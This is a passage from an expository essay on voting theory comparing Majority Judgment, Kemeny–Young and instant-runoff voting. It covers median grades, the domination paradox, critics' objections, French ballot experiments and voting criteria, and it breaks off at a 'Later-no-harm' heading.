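The majority gauge elects Royal because slightly more voters rated her above Good than did so for Bayrou, even though many more also rated her below Good. Bayrou was the Condorcet winner in this precinct. In the pairwise results that Balinski and Laraki calculated from the grades, he beat Royal by 53.5% to 46.5%. Kemeny–Young would therefore have elected him, and so would a median rule with any of Fabre's tie-breaks.

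Le Pen's place in the 2012 poll also depends on the tie-break. She is eighth by the majority gauge, seventh by the usual judgment and sixth by the other two. Her supporters and opponents were nearly equal in number, but both groups were large, and the majority gauge uses only the larger one.

Balinski and Laraki have argued that Majority Judgment is the only median rule with certain valuable properties, including monotonicity (a better grade never hurts a candidate). Fabre replies that their result holds only for a continuous scale. With a short list of grades, other median rules are also monotonic, and some are continuous as well. Fabre regards the properties that remain unique to Majority Judgment as peculiarities of the method rather than things everyone would want from a voting rule. Fabre's point applies to a public election with six grades, so the case for the highest median does not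 by itself settle which tie-break to use.

### What the median optimises

A candidate's median grade is the highest grade that an absolute majority of voters will grant, and Majority Judgment elects the candidate with the highest median. The median is also the grade closest overall to the voters' grades for that candidate. If the grades are numbered from 0 for Reject to 5 for Excellent, the distance between two grades is the difference between their numbers. The table shows the total distance from each possible final grade for Ben to the 100 grades he received.

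| Final grade | From 35 Excellents | From 25 Goods | From 40 Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Very Good | 35 | 25 | 160 | 220 |
| Good | 70 | 0 | 120 | 190 |
| Fair | 105 | 25 | 80 | 210 |
| Poor | 140 | 50 | 40 | 230 |
| Reject | 175 | 75 | 0 | 250 |

Good has the smallest total distance from the voters' grades. Raising Ben's final grade from Good to Very Good would move it one step closer to 35 voters' grades and one step further from 65, adding 30 to the total. Lowering it to Fair would move it one step closer to 40 and one step further from 60, adding 20. When the number of voters is even and the two middle grades differ, both have the same total, as does any grade between them, so choosing the lower one is a separate decision.

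The steps between grades need not be equal, because a change of one grade reduces the total distance only if it moves closer to more than half the voters. Balinski and Laraki prove that the middle grades always minimise the total, provided that distances add up along the scale and are the same for every voter. Averages depend more on the numbers assigned to the grades. With equal steps, Ben averages 2.5 and Cleo 2.35. If Poor were worth 1.5 instead of 1, Cleo's average would rise to 2.55 and she would win without any voter changing a grade.

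Minimising distance gives each candidate a final grade, but it does not choose the winner. Ben wins because his median is the highest, even though his total distance of 190 is larger than Ada's 120 and Cleo's 115. His total is the largest because voters disagree about him the most.

### Why the two medians differ

Kemeny–Young and Majority Judgment both find a central ballot, the one closest overall to the voters' ballots. *Deepest voting on rankings* (Aubin, Rolland and colleagues, 2026) describes rules of this type as finding a central voter, who may be imaginary, and electing that voter's favourite. Under Majority Judgment, the central ballot is a list of grades, and its distance from a voter's ballot is the total number of steps between their grades across all candidates. Under Kemeny–Young, the central ballot is a ranking, and the distance is the number of pairs of candidates that the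 two ballots order differently.

In the election of 100 voters, the central list of grades is Good for Ben and Fair for both Cleo and Ada, a ballot that nobody cast. The central ranking, which 15 people cast, puts Cleo first, Ada second and Ben last, even though Ben has the highest grade in the central list.

One reason for the difference is that Majority Judgment finds each candidate's median separately, so the result doesn't depend on which voters gave which grades. Suppose the 25 people who graded Cleo Excellent had all graded Ben Reject, and Ben's other grades had come from the remaining 75 voters. Ben and Cleo would each have the same number of every grade as before, so Ben would still win under Majority Judgment. But all 60 voters who graded Ben Good or Excellent would now have graded Cleo only Fair or Poor, so Ben would beat Cleo by 60 to 40 instead of losing by 65 to 35.

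The other reason is that grades contain information that rankings leave out. If Ada's 40 supporters had graded her Excellent instead of Fair, every voter's ranking would have stayed the same, and Kemeny–Young would still have elected Cleo. But 55 voters would then have graded Ada Very Good or better, and she would have won under Majority Judgment.

Ben's victory under Majority Judgment depends on the grades themselves, particularly those of the 25 voters who preferred Cleo but still graded him Good. Taking each candidate's median is not enough to elect him. Bucklin voting, which Aubin and colleagues also discuss, elects the candidate with the best median position on ranked ballots. On these ballots, Cleo and Ada both have a median position of second, and Ben has third.

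## Why choose the highest median grade, and what critics answer

Majority Judgment elects Ben even though a majority prefers Cleo to him and a majority prefers Ada to him. Balinski and Laraki can accept such results because they do not think majority preference should always decide an election, even one between two candidates. Their argument starts with the information that rankings leave out.

### The case for grades

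A ranking shows which candidates a voter prefers, but not how good the voter thinks they are. Jacques Chirac received 19.88% of the vote in the first round of the 2002 French presidential election and 82.2% in the runoff, mostly from people who wanted to stop Jean-Marie Le Pen. The 2017 runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen had 5.5 million fewer valid votes than the first round. Laraki thinks many voters refused to support either candidate but would have graded one Poor and the other Inadequate if the ballot had let them.

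Second place on a ranked ballot is just as hard to interpret. In the Orsay experiment, about two thirds of voters' second-highest grades were Good or lower, but a ranked ballot would have recorded only that the candidates given those grades came second.

Voters are also meant to grade each candidate independently of the others. Balinski and Laraki distinguish a candidate's merit from a voter's satisfaction with the result. Many left-wing voters in 2002 were delighted to see Chirac beat Le Pen but would have hated to see him beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin. They could have graded him Acceptable in either case. If voters grade this way, removing a losing candidate does not change the other candidates' grades, so it cannot change the winner.

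Rules based on rankings cannot guarantee that the comparison between two candidates is unaffected by the other candidates, and Balinski and Laraki show why with a short proof of a version of Arrow's theorem. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, with two candidates, majority rule is the only rule based on preferences that treats all voters alike and both candidates alike, always gives a result, and lets one extra supporter break a tie. If other candidates must make no difference, majority rule has to decide every pair, and the outcome can be a cycle. If voters grade the candidates instead, infinitely many rules meet all the requirements, including Majority Judgment and electing the candidate with the highest average grade. All of these rules use only the number of each grade that each candidate received.

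This guarantee assumes that voters give each candidate the same grade whoever else is standing. A voter who saves Excellent for the best candidate standing will grade differently when the field changes, and a losing candidate can then affect the result.

Balinski and Laraki reject averages partly because voters can manipulate them easily, and partly because an average makes sense only if every step on the scale is worth the same. In diving, going from 9 to 9½ is much harder than going from 4½ to 5, so they consider sums of such marks meaningless. Danish schools attach the numbers 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0 to their six grades to make the steps comparable. The median doesn't require comparable steps because it depends only on the order of the grades.

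*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) adds that a majority can always settle on the median grade, because grades, unlike candidates, come in an agreed order. This is Black's theorem applied to grades instead of candidates, and it explains the "majority" in the method's name. But the theorem only covers choosing a grade for one candidate. In *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, the economist Laslier (2018) objects that this does not show that comparing medians is a good way to choose between candidates.

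### The domination paradox

The most original part of the case for Majority Judgment is an argument against majority rule between two candidates. In Laraki's example, 40% of voters grade A Excellent, 36% Acceptable and 24% Inadequate. For B the figures are 36%, 34% and 30%. A has more of the highest grade and fewer of the lowest, and Laraki thinks that any good method must elect A. But the grades could have come from these four groups:

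| Share of voters | Grade for A | Grade for B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable | A |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate | A |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent | B |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable | B |

Here 60% of the voters prefer B, so B wins under majority rule and under any ranked method that reduces to it when there are two candidates. B wins even though A's grades dominate B's, which is called the domination paradox. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, for every grade, at least as many voters give that candidate that grade or better, and for some grade more voters do. Majority Judgment never elects a candidate whose grades are dominated by a rival's. In this example both candidates have a majority grade of Acceptable. The tie-break compares the shares of voters who graded each candidate above and below Acceptable, and A wins because the largest of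 these four shares is the 40% who graded A above it.

The paradox also occurs in the election of 100 voters. Ben has 35 Excellents to Ada's none, 60 grades of Good or better to her 15, and 40 Rejects to her 45. He is ahead at every level, but 55 voters prefer Ada to him. Cleo's grades are also better than Ada's at every level, yet IRV elects Ada. Kemeny–Young avoids this by electing Cleo, but it ranks Ada above Ben and would elect Ada if Cleo withdrew.

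Balinski and Laraki connect the paradox with a question the political scientist Robert Dahl raised in 1956 about whether a majority with only a slight preference should be able to override a minority with a strong one. In Laraki's example, all of B's supporters put the candidates one grade apart, while three quarters of A's supporters put them two grades apart.

A defender of majority rule can answer that the totals don't show how many voters prefer each candidate. The same totals would arise if 10% of voters graded A one step above B and the other 90% graded the two alike, so that nobody preferred B. Any rule that uses only the totals must treat that electorate and Laraki's alike. But in Laraki's, electing A would give 60% of the voters the candidate they like less, and if A were already in office, they could vote to replace A with B. The claim that A is clearly better also assumes that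 an Excellent from one voter can make up for an Excellent from another, whereas a pairwise count only compares each voter's opinion of A with the same voter's opinion of B.

Two other arguments support majority rule. With two candidates, nobody can gain by voting against their real preference. Where there is a right answer, Condorcet's argument about votes as evidence also supports the majority. Laraki replies to Condorcet's argument by citing the philosopher Michael Morreau, who found that a majority-grade method is more likely than plurality to identify the correct decision.

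Laslier accepts that majority rule can be unfair to a minority with strong preferences, but denies that the median solves the problem. In one of his examples, 101 voters grade two candidates out of 20:

| Voters | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A hundred voters prefer A to B by nine points each, and one prefers B by a single point. B still wins because its median grade is 10 and A's is 9, even though A has more supporters and they have stronger preferences.

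Balinski (2018) replied in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire* that the example is extremely improbable. It works only because nobody gives A a grade between 9 and 20, so the middle voter alone could set A's median anywhere in that range. Balinski says no candidate's grades had such a gap in any experiment with about a hundred voters or more.

That is a fair reply, but the domination paradox also depends mainly on invented ballots. Balinski and Laraki take the grades François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy received in the 2012 poll, where Hollande's dominate Sarkozy's, and rearrange them into ballots that would give Sarkozy a two-way vote by 59.57% to 26.19%. In the actual poll, only 40.31% of voters preferred Sarkozy, and Hollande won the runoff with 51.6%.

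Their paper's closest thing to a real case comes from a six-member jury at Paris-Dauphine University that graded applicants for doctoral fellowships in 2015. Two applicants, D and E, received identical sets of grades, but two jurors preferred D, one preferred E and three graded them equally. If the juror who preferred E had raised E's grade from Very Good to Excellent, E's grades would have dominated D's, but D would still have won by two votes to one. So the paradox could easily occur in a small jury. No one knows how often it occurs in large elections, because ranked ballots do not record the grades needed to detect it.

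### When the two kinds of majority agree

Balinski and Laraki answer the complaint that Majority Judgment ignores majority preference mainly with a theorem about polarised pairs of candidates. An electorate is polarised between A and B if, whenever one voter grades A higher than another voter does, the first grades B no higher than the second. According to the theorem, Majority Judgment is the only rule based on grades that satisfies May's requirements, avoids the paradoxes of Condorcet and Arrow, and agrees with majority rule on every polarised pair.

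The agreement is easy to see when an odd number of voters are ordered from the one who grades A highest to the one who grades A lowest. B's grades run in the opposite direction, so the middle voter gives both candidates their medians. If that voter grades A above B, so does everyone earlier in the order, because they grade A at least as high and B no higher. Together with the middle voter, they are a majority. If the middle voter gives both candidates the same grade, the tie-break works outwards from the middle, and the first voter with a preference is on whichever side has more such voters.

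Balinski illustrates this by arranging the 2012 grades so that the voters who grade Hollande highest grade Sarkozy lowest. Hollande then wins the two-way vote by 50.75% to 43.28%, and also wins under Majority Judgment. Each candidate's grade totals are the same as in the arrangement that gave Sarkozy his large majority.

Laslier's 101 voters are nearly the opposite of a polarised electorate, since the 50 who grade A highest also grade B highest. Ada and Ben are not a polarised pair either, since the 15 Cleo supporters who graded Ada Very Good and Ben Good rated both more highly than Ada's own 40 supporters did. Most real electorates probably lie between these extremes. At Orsay, 14.3% of voters gave Sarkozy and Ségolène Royal the same grade, and 4.1% gave both their highest grade.

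The theorem shows that the two principles give the same result when voters are most sharply opposed, but not which principle is right when their results differ. Balinski and Laraki hold that majority rule cannot go wrong on polarised pairs because it respects domination there. Someone who does not accept domination as the test has no reason to trust majority rule more on polarised pairs than on others.

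### Do voters mean the same thing by a grade?

Comparing one voter's Good with another's makes sense only if they mean roughly the same by it. In the election of 100 voters, 25 people who prefer Cleo grade Ben Good. If they thought just as well of him but had a stricter standard for Good, they might grade him Fair. Ben's majority grade would then fall to Fair, the same as Cleo's, and each would have 40 grades below Fair. The longer tie-break would elect Cleo, because her 40 are Poors and his are Rejects. The winner would change even though nobody had changed their opinion of either candidate.

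The Orsay experiment partly tested whether voters share a language of grades. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially in the three precincts, 1,752 also filled in the experimental ballot, and 1,733 of those ballots were valid. Balinski and Laraki compared how often voters in each precinct used each grade. The table gives the average number of times each grade appeared on a ballot, which listed 12 candidates.

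| Grade | 1st precinct | 6th precinct | 12th precinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Very Good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceptable | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| To Reject | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Voters in all three precincts used the grades in much the same proportions, even though Sarkozy beat Royal in the 1st precinct in the official runoff and lost to her in the other two. Random samples of the ballots gave similar averages. The grades also predicted a runoff result close to the actual one. Counting a vote for whichever of the two a voter had graded higher, and splitting the ties, gave Royal 52.3% across the three precincts, and she received 51.3% two weeks later.

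These results show that voters could use the scale sensibly, but they are weak evidence that the words meant the same to everyone. If every precinct has a similar mix of strict and generous graders, the precinct averages will match however much individual voters differ. Random samples from one set of ballots will resemble each other whatever voters mean by the words. The runoff prediction depends only on how each voter ranks the two candidates, so it would work equally well if every voter defined Good differently.

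Delemazure, Brunetti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Grades Have Absolute Meaning*, tested the claim more directly. In their online experiment, 1,955 participants graded candidates for the French presidency on scales with different numbers of grades, and the grades candidates received changed significantly with the scale. Some change is inevitable, because a voter whose preferred grade is missing has to choose another. But Delemazure and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a grade such as Good also depends on how many other grades are on the ballot, so it is not absolute.

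Earlier French experiments with numerical scales support the same conclusion. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) found that grades could not be converted from one scale to another simply by stretching the scale, although voters' rankings of the candidates were not inconsistent.

The claim that grades are absolute therefore looks wrong, at least in the strong sense in which Balinski and Laraki made it. A Good on a five-grade ballot does not mean the same as a Good on a seven-grade one, so officials should not compare majority grades from elections that used different scales. The number of grades may also affect who wins, so the law should fix it long before anyone knows the candidates. If the other grades on a ballot affect what Good means, the other candidates might too. That would weaken the claim that losing candidates do not affect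 the result, though an experiment that varies only the scale cannot test this.

Voters in a single election may still understand the ballot's words in roughly the same way, because they all have the same ballot, even if a different one would have changed that understanding. Balinski argues that a voter might hesitate between two neighbouring grades, such as Excellent and Very Good, but not between grades further apart. Laraki adds that other ballots are no better in this respect, since first choices also mean different things to different voters. This is a good argument for letting voters express more, but a pairwise count does not need first choices to mean the same thing, because it never treats them as a measure of quality. Majority Judgment depends much more on shared meanings, and the example of Ben and Cleo shows that a difference of one grade can change the winner.

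### Does the median ignore half the voters?

Laslier's broader objection is that Majority Judgment satisfies the half of the electorate that is easiest to satisfy and disregards the rest. He compares it with a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a policy should be judged by how it treats the person who does worst under it. For each candidate, Majority Judgment in effect considers only the half of the voters who like that candidate most and finds the least satisfied among them. It elects the candidate for whom that voter is most satisfied.

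For Ben, that half comes from the 60 voters who graded him Good or better. The other 40 graded him Reject, but grading him Fair would have had the same effect, because both grades are below Good. Laslier thinks this conflicts with the idea that democracy means everyone participates.

Balinski replies that one can also describe the median from the other end, as the highest grade left after setting aside the top half, so by Laslier's reasoning the rule would neglect the whole population. Balinski argues that it neglects nobody, because each voter who arrives or leaves moves the middle, and any voter who changes a grade may move it too.

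Both points are correct but concern different things. Every voter helps determine the median, so the 40 who rejected Ben do count against him. But the median does not reflect how far a grade is from the middle, whether above or below it. If Ben's 35 Excellents had all been Goods, he would still have won. Laslier acknowledges that majority rule does not measure strength of feeling either, but he objects that a graded ballot leads voters to expect the count to include it. Balinski answers with the arranged Hollande–Sarkozy ballots, in which the candidate with fewer but more intense supporters wins. Grades can therefore help an intense minority, but Laslier's example of 101 voters shows that they do not always do so.

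Laslier also uses an example by the mathematician Warren Smith, loosely modelled on the 2000 American election:

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Nader wins with a median of 6, against 4 for Gore and 0 for Bush, although 97% of voters prefer Gore to Nader. Gore loses because his supporters grade Nader slightly higher than Nader's supporters grade Gore. Laslier calls this a spoiler effect, but it does not violate the guarantee about losing candidates, because Nader is the winner.

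Balinski rejects the example as fiction. He argues that real voters spread their grades much more widely, and that on these numbers Nader would also beat Bush head to head, which is politically inconceivable. Approval voting, which Laslier supports, would also elect Nader if voters approved everyone they graded 6 or higher. The example still shows that low grades can decide an election when no candidate has a high median. It is most relevant to deeply divided electorates, where about half the voters reject each main candidate.

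Laslier and Balinski also disagree about voters who have no preference between the leading candidates. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends grade two restaurants. A has a median of Quite Good and B of Acceptable, so they choose A. Then two more friends arrive who like the restaurants equally. If the newcomers grade both restaurants Acceptable, the group still chooses A. If they grade both Excellent, B's median rises to Good while A's stays at Quite Good, and B wins. Laslier thinks that people who are indifferent between two options should not affect the choice between them. Balinski thinks they should, because someone who finds both options excellent holds a different opinion from someone who finds both inadequate. That is a reason to give the restaurants different grades in the two cases, but it is less clear why it should change which one the group prefers.

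Other critics include Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, Steven Brams and Paul Edelman. According to Laraki, critics have concentrated on the no-show paradox and on the fact that the rule does not always elect a Condorcet winner. But Laslier cites Felsenthal and Machover as arguing more broadly that comparing medians produces a range of counterintuitive results. Balinski answers such criticisms by saying that people can invent a paradox for any voting method, so what matters is whether it happens in practice. He also lists Edelman among scholars whose assessments of Majority Judgment differ from Laslier's, so Edelman is not simply an opponent.

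### Centrists and extremes

Laraki claims that Majority Judgment is less biased for or against centrists than any of the main alternatives. He says plurality disadvantages centrists most, while Borda's rule and averages favour them most. Condorcet methods favour centrists less than those two, but more than Majority Judgment does. Laraki considers Majority Judgment's balance a strength, because most people he has discussed it with want centrists to be able to win, but not always.

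Laslier reaches a less favourable conclusion using a simple model. Voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and grade closer candidates higher. Every candidate between 0.25 and 0.75 has half the voters within a distance of 0.25, so all these candidates get the same median grade. Balinski welcomes this because it lets candidates with a range of opinions compete instead of pushing them all towards the centre.

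Laslier then moves 1% of the voters from the left half to the right, so that the halves hold 49% and 51%. The median voter is now at about 0.51, and a candidate there would beat any other head to head. But the position with the highest median grade moves from the centre to about 0.755, the middle of the right-wing half.

The advantage of that position is very small, however. Half the voters are within 0.245 of it, compared with 0.250 for the centrist. On a ballot with six or seven grades, both candidates would usually have the same majority grade, and the tie-break would decide. Suppose voters give Excellent to candidates within 0.1 of them, Very Good up to 0.2, Good up to 0.3, and lower grades beyond that. The right-wing candidate has 40.8% of grades above Good and 44.6% below, and the centrist has about 40% on each side. The largest group is the 44.6% who grade the right-wing candidate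 below Good, so the centrist wins. The right-wing candidate would win instead if the boundary between two grades fell between 0.245 and 0.250, so Laslier's result depends on a very fine scale or a boundary that happens to fall in that gap.

Renard (2023), in *Jugement majoritaire (II)*, extends the argument to two dimensions by asking where a town should build a library. Residents grade each site by how long it takes them to get there. A central site gets a median grade of Very Good because 16 of 30 residents live within ten minutes of it. A site in a crowded northern district gets Excellent, although everyone in the two southern districts finds it unsatisfactory or worse. Renard concludes that the median rewards positions that please a compact 51% and may strongly displease everyone else. This is true, but a candidate who is the favourite of 51% of voters also wins under plurality, IRV and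 Kemeny–Young. The example is an argument against majority rule in general, and people who find it convincing should probably prefer some kind of average.

Actual ballots give Laraki's claim some support. In the three Orsay precincts in 2007, the centrist Bayrou came third in the official vote but first under Majority Judgment. In the 12th precinct, however, Royal won under Majority Judgment, even though Bayrou was the Condorcet winner there. The official first-round shares in that precinct were close to the national ones with Royal's and Sarkozy's swapped, so Balinski and Laraki think Sarkozy might have won a national election under Majority Judgment.

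They explain Royal's victory by the grades voters gave their second choices. Bayrou was acceptable to both sides, but only 40% of the voters who gave Royal their highest grade, and 34% of those who gave it to Sarkozy, graded him Very Good or better. These grades were enough to win him most pairwise votes from each side, but not to guarantee him the highest majority grade.

This is still weak evidence for a general claim. Orsay is one suburb, and its voters knew the experimental ballots would not count. The 2012 poll involves the same centrist, and Royal's win in the 12th precinct depended on the tie-breaking rule. The results fit Laraki's view that Majority Judgment helps centrists more than plurality does and less than Condorcet methods do. They cannot show that Majority Judgment has the right amount of bias, because that depends on how often one thinks a centrist should win.

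The evidence that Majority Judgment holds back extreme candidates is a little stronger. Jean-Marie Le Pen came fourth in the official vote in the Orsay precincts but last of 12 under Majority Judgment, with 74.4% of voters choosing To Reject. Marine Le Pen's fall in the 2012 poll had a similar cause. The ballot itself may explain part of this. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports that adding a negative grade to a numerical scale hurt polarising candidates in a 2017 experiment. "To Reject" may have a similar effect on a verbal scale, but it would matter less under the median than under an average. For a candidate whose majority grade is Fair, a Reject lowers the result no more than a Poor does, except in the rare ties that the majority gauge cannot break.

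## Checking the three rules against voting criteria

Theorists compare voting rules using criteria, which are properties a rule may have. A rule fails a criterion if it lacks the property in even one possible election, so a failure may be common, rare or purely theoretical.

| Criterion | What it requires | IRV | Kemeny–Young | Majority Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favourite | A candidate whom more than half the voters prefer to all the others wins | Pass | Pass | Fail, unless those voters give the top grade to that candidate alone |
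| Condorcet winner | A candidate who beats each rival one to one wins | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Condorcet loser | A candidate who loses to each rival one to one does not win | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Monotonicity | Ranking or grading the winner higher, with no other change, does not make them lose | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Participation | Voters never get a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying at home | Fail | Fail with four or more candidates | Fail with four or more grades |
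| Consistency across districts | A candidate who wins two districts separately wins when they are counted together | Fail | Fail (holds for complete rankings) | Fail |
| Independence of clones | Adding or removing a near-copy of a candidate neither helps nor hurts anyone else | Pass | Fail | Pass if clones get identical grades |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing a losing candidate does not change the winner | Fail | Fail | Pass if voters keep their other grades the same |
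| Later-no-harm | Ranking or grading further candidates cannot make one's favourite lose | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Most of these criteria were written for rankings, so applying them to Majority Judgment takes some interpretation. In the table, a voter counts as preferring whichever candidate they grade higher. On that reading, a majority's favourite can lose under Majority Judgment. If Cleo withdrew from the election of 100 voters, 55 would prefer Ada to Ben, but Ben would still win by Good to Fair. However, if more than half the voters grade one candidate Excellent and everyone else lower, that candidate wins, because no rival can have a majority grade of Excellent.

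Kemeny–Young always puts a Condorcet loser last, for the same reason that it puts a Condorcet winner first.

### Monotonicity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 17 voters in which a candidate loses by gaining support. The example uses a two-round runoff, which gives the same result as IRV when there are three candidates and voters keep the same rankings in both rounds.

| Voters | Original ranking | New ranking |
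|---|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |

At first A and B have six first choices each and C has five. C is eliminated, all five ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. Then two voters who ranked C last move A from second place to first. A now has eight first choices, C has five and B has four, so B is eliminated instead. B's four ballots pass to C, who beats A by 9 to 8.

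Voters are unlikely to plan something like this, but *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) argues that it can happen by accident as support shifts during an ordinary campaign. The Alaska special election was close enough for this to happen. Peltola would have lost if 5,164 people who ranked only Palin had ranked Peltola first instead. Palin would then have finished one vote behind Begich and been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 3,244 votes.

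This cannot happen under the other two rules. When a voter moves the Kemeny–Young winner above another candidate, every ranking that puts the winner first gains one vote, and no other ranking gains more. Under Majority Judgment, a higher grade never lowers a candidate's position.

### Participation

A rule that fails the participation criterion suffers from the no-show paradox. In the 100-voter election, suppose 11 of Ben's 35 supporters stay at home. Ben then has 24 first choices to Cleo's 25, so he is eliminated first. His ballots pass to Cleo, who beats Ada by 49 to 40. If the 11 vote, they get Ada, their last choice, instead of Cleo, their second.

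Majority Judgment can fail with only two candidates and five voters:

| Voters | Grades for X | Grades for Y |
|---|---|---|
| First three | Fair, Fair, Fair | Excellent, Poor, Poor |
| Two more | Excellent, Excellent | Very Good, Very Good |

With only the first three voters, X wins by Fair to Poor. The other two both prefer X, but their votes raise Y's majority grade to Very Good and leave X's at Fair, so Y wins. Each candidate gains two high grades, which move the median up one place in the sorted list of grades, to another Fair for X but to a Very Good for Y. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* notes that the paradox cannot occur with three grades, but three grades are too few for most of the voters at Orsay.

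Kemeny–Young needs four candidates to fail. Here is an example with 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b |
| 5 | d, b, c, a |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

The best ranking is d, b, c, a, so d wins. This ranking overrules only the majority for a over d, which has a margin of 5. Putting a first would overrule the majorities for b and c over a, which have margins of 3 each. Suppose four more voters take part, all ranking d, a, b, c. Now a beats each of the other three candidates by 10 to 9, so a is the Condorcet winner and wins the election. By voting, the four caused their first choice, d, to lose.

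*Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) defines monotonicity more broadly, so that adding voters who rank the winner first must not make that candidate lose. Kemeny–Young fails this version of the criterion.

With three candidates, Kemeny–Young passes, ties aside. It elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, counting a victory as a negative defeat. A new vote improves all of the favourite's margins by one and worsens all of the last choice's margins by one, so it cannot make the favourite lose or the last choice win.

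### Consistency across districts

The five voters in the Majority Judgment example also show that the method fails consistency. Suppose the first three represent 3,000 people in one district and the other two represent 2,000 in another. X wins the first district by Fair to Poor and the second by Excellent to Very Good, but Y wins the combined count by Very Good to Fair. A candidate's combined majority grade always lies within the range of the two district grades, but it can equal the higher one for Y and the lower one for X, as it does here.

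For IRV, McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, use a 2022 election for the Alaska Senate. Cathy Giessel won, but the ballots can be divided into two groups that both elect Roger Holland:

| Ballots | Cacy | Giessel | Holland | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,614 | 486 | 624 | 504 | Holland 737, Giessel 735 |
| 15,095 | 5,035 | 5,029 | 5,031 | Holland 6,887, Cacy 6,337 |
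| All 16,709 | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Giessel 7,883, Holland 5,953 |

Holland beats Giessel in the small group because most of the votes transferred from Roselynn Cacy go to him. In the large group, Giessel is eliminated first, so he doesn't face her in the final round. If the same ballots are divided differently, Cacy wins in both groups.

McCune and Wilson reduced 416 real elections to their last three candidates and found that 103 of them (24.8%) could be divided in this way. But most of these divisions mean nothing to voters. Only nine of 304 elections (3.0%) failed when the groups had to consist of whole precincts, and one of 84 failed when they had to consist of whole state House districts.

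Kemeny–Young is consistent about complete rankings but not about winners, as the example with Condorcet's 60 voters showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof that every Condorcet rule has this problem. In one district, two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. Suppose B wins or ties there. In a second district, one voter ranks A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, so B wins again. But in the combined vote A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A wins. If the rule had chosen A or C in the first district, a similar second district would produce the same contradiction.

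### Clones and other losing candidates

Oregon's 1934 election for governor shows why clones matter. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. In *Obvious Independence of Clones*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) give the result as 116,677 votes for the Democrat Charles Martin, 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. Martin won even though the two Republicans received 182,442 votes between them.

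The economist Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in 1987 as a group of candidates whom every voter ranks with no outsider in between. Removing one of them should not change whether the group wins, or which outsider wins if the group loses. IRV passes because when a clone is eliminated, its ballots go to another clone if one remains. Adding clones can hurt a group's chances under plurality and help them under Borda's rule.

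Under Kemeny–Young, a clone can change the winner in an election with a cycle:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | X, Y, Z |
| 32 | Y, Z, X |
| 28 | Z, X, Y |

The majorities are 68 to 32 for X over Y, 72 to 28 for Y over Z and 60 to 40 for Z over X. Kemeny–Young overrules the weakest, which has a margin of 20, and elects X. If Z's deputy also stands and every voter ranks the deputy directly below Z, keeping X on top means overruling two majorities of 60 to 40, whose margins total 40. Putting X last overrules only the majority for X over Y, which has a margin of 36. The best ranking becomes Y, Z, deputy, X, so the deputy's entry changes the winner from X to Y.

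The same three groups show how an ordinary loser can affect the result. X wins the original three-way race, but if Y withdraws, Z beats X by 60 to 40. IRV also elects X in the three-way race and would also switch to Z. In the election of 100 voters, Ben loses under IRV, but his withdrawal would change the winner from Ada to Cleo.

Majority Judgment passes both tests if voters grade each candidate without regard to the rest of the field, and if clones are candidates to whom every voter gives the same grade. If clones only have to be next to each other in every voter's order, it can fail. Suppose three voters grade X, X's deputy and Y as follows:

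| Voter | X | X's deputy | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Excellent | Fair |
| 2 | Good | Poor | Reject |
| 3 | Poor | Reject | Excellent |

No voter places Y between the other two. X wins with a majority grade of Good, but without X, Y beats the deputy with a majority grade of Fair to the deputy's Poor.

Perfect clones probably never occur in large elections. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish council elections, even though parties often had several candidates. Delemazure also proves that with four or more candidates, IRV's guarantee does not extend to near-clones, however few voters separate them. In practice, IRV still passed the test for 94% of the nearly 700 pairs that at least 80% of voters ranked together, compared with 84% for plurality.

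Even if a voting rule is fully independent of clones, this helps only if politicians believe it. Berker and colleagues point out that a candidate might otherwise still withdraw for fear that supporters would blame them for a defeat. They argue that IRV has an advantage because its independence of clones is unusually easy to see.

### Later-no-harm

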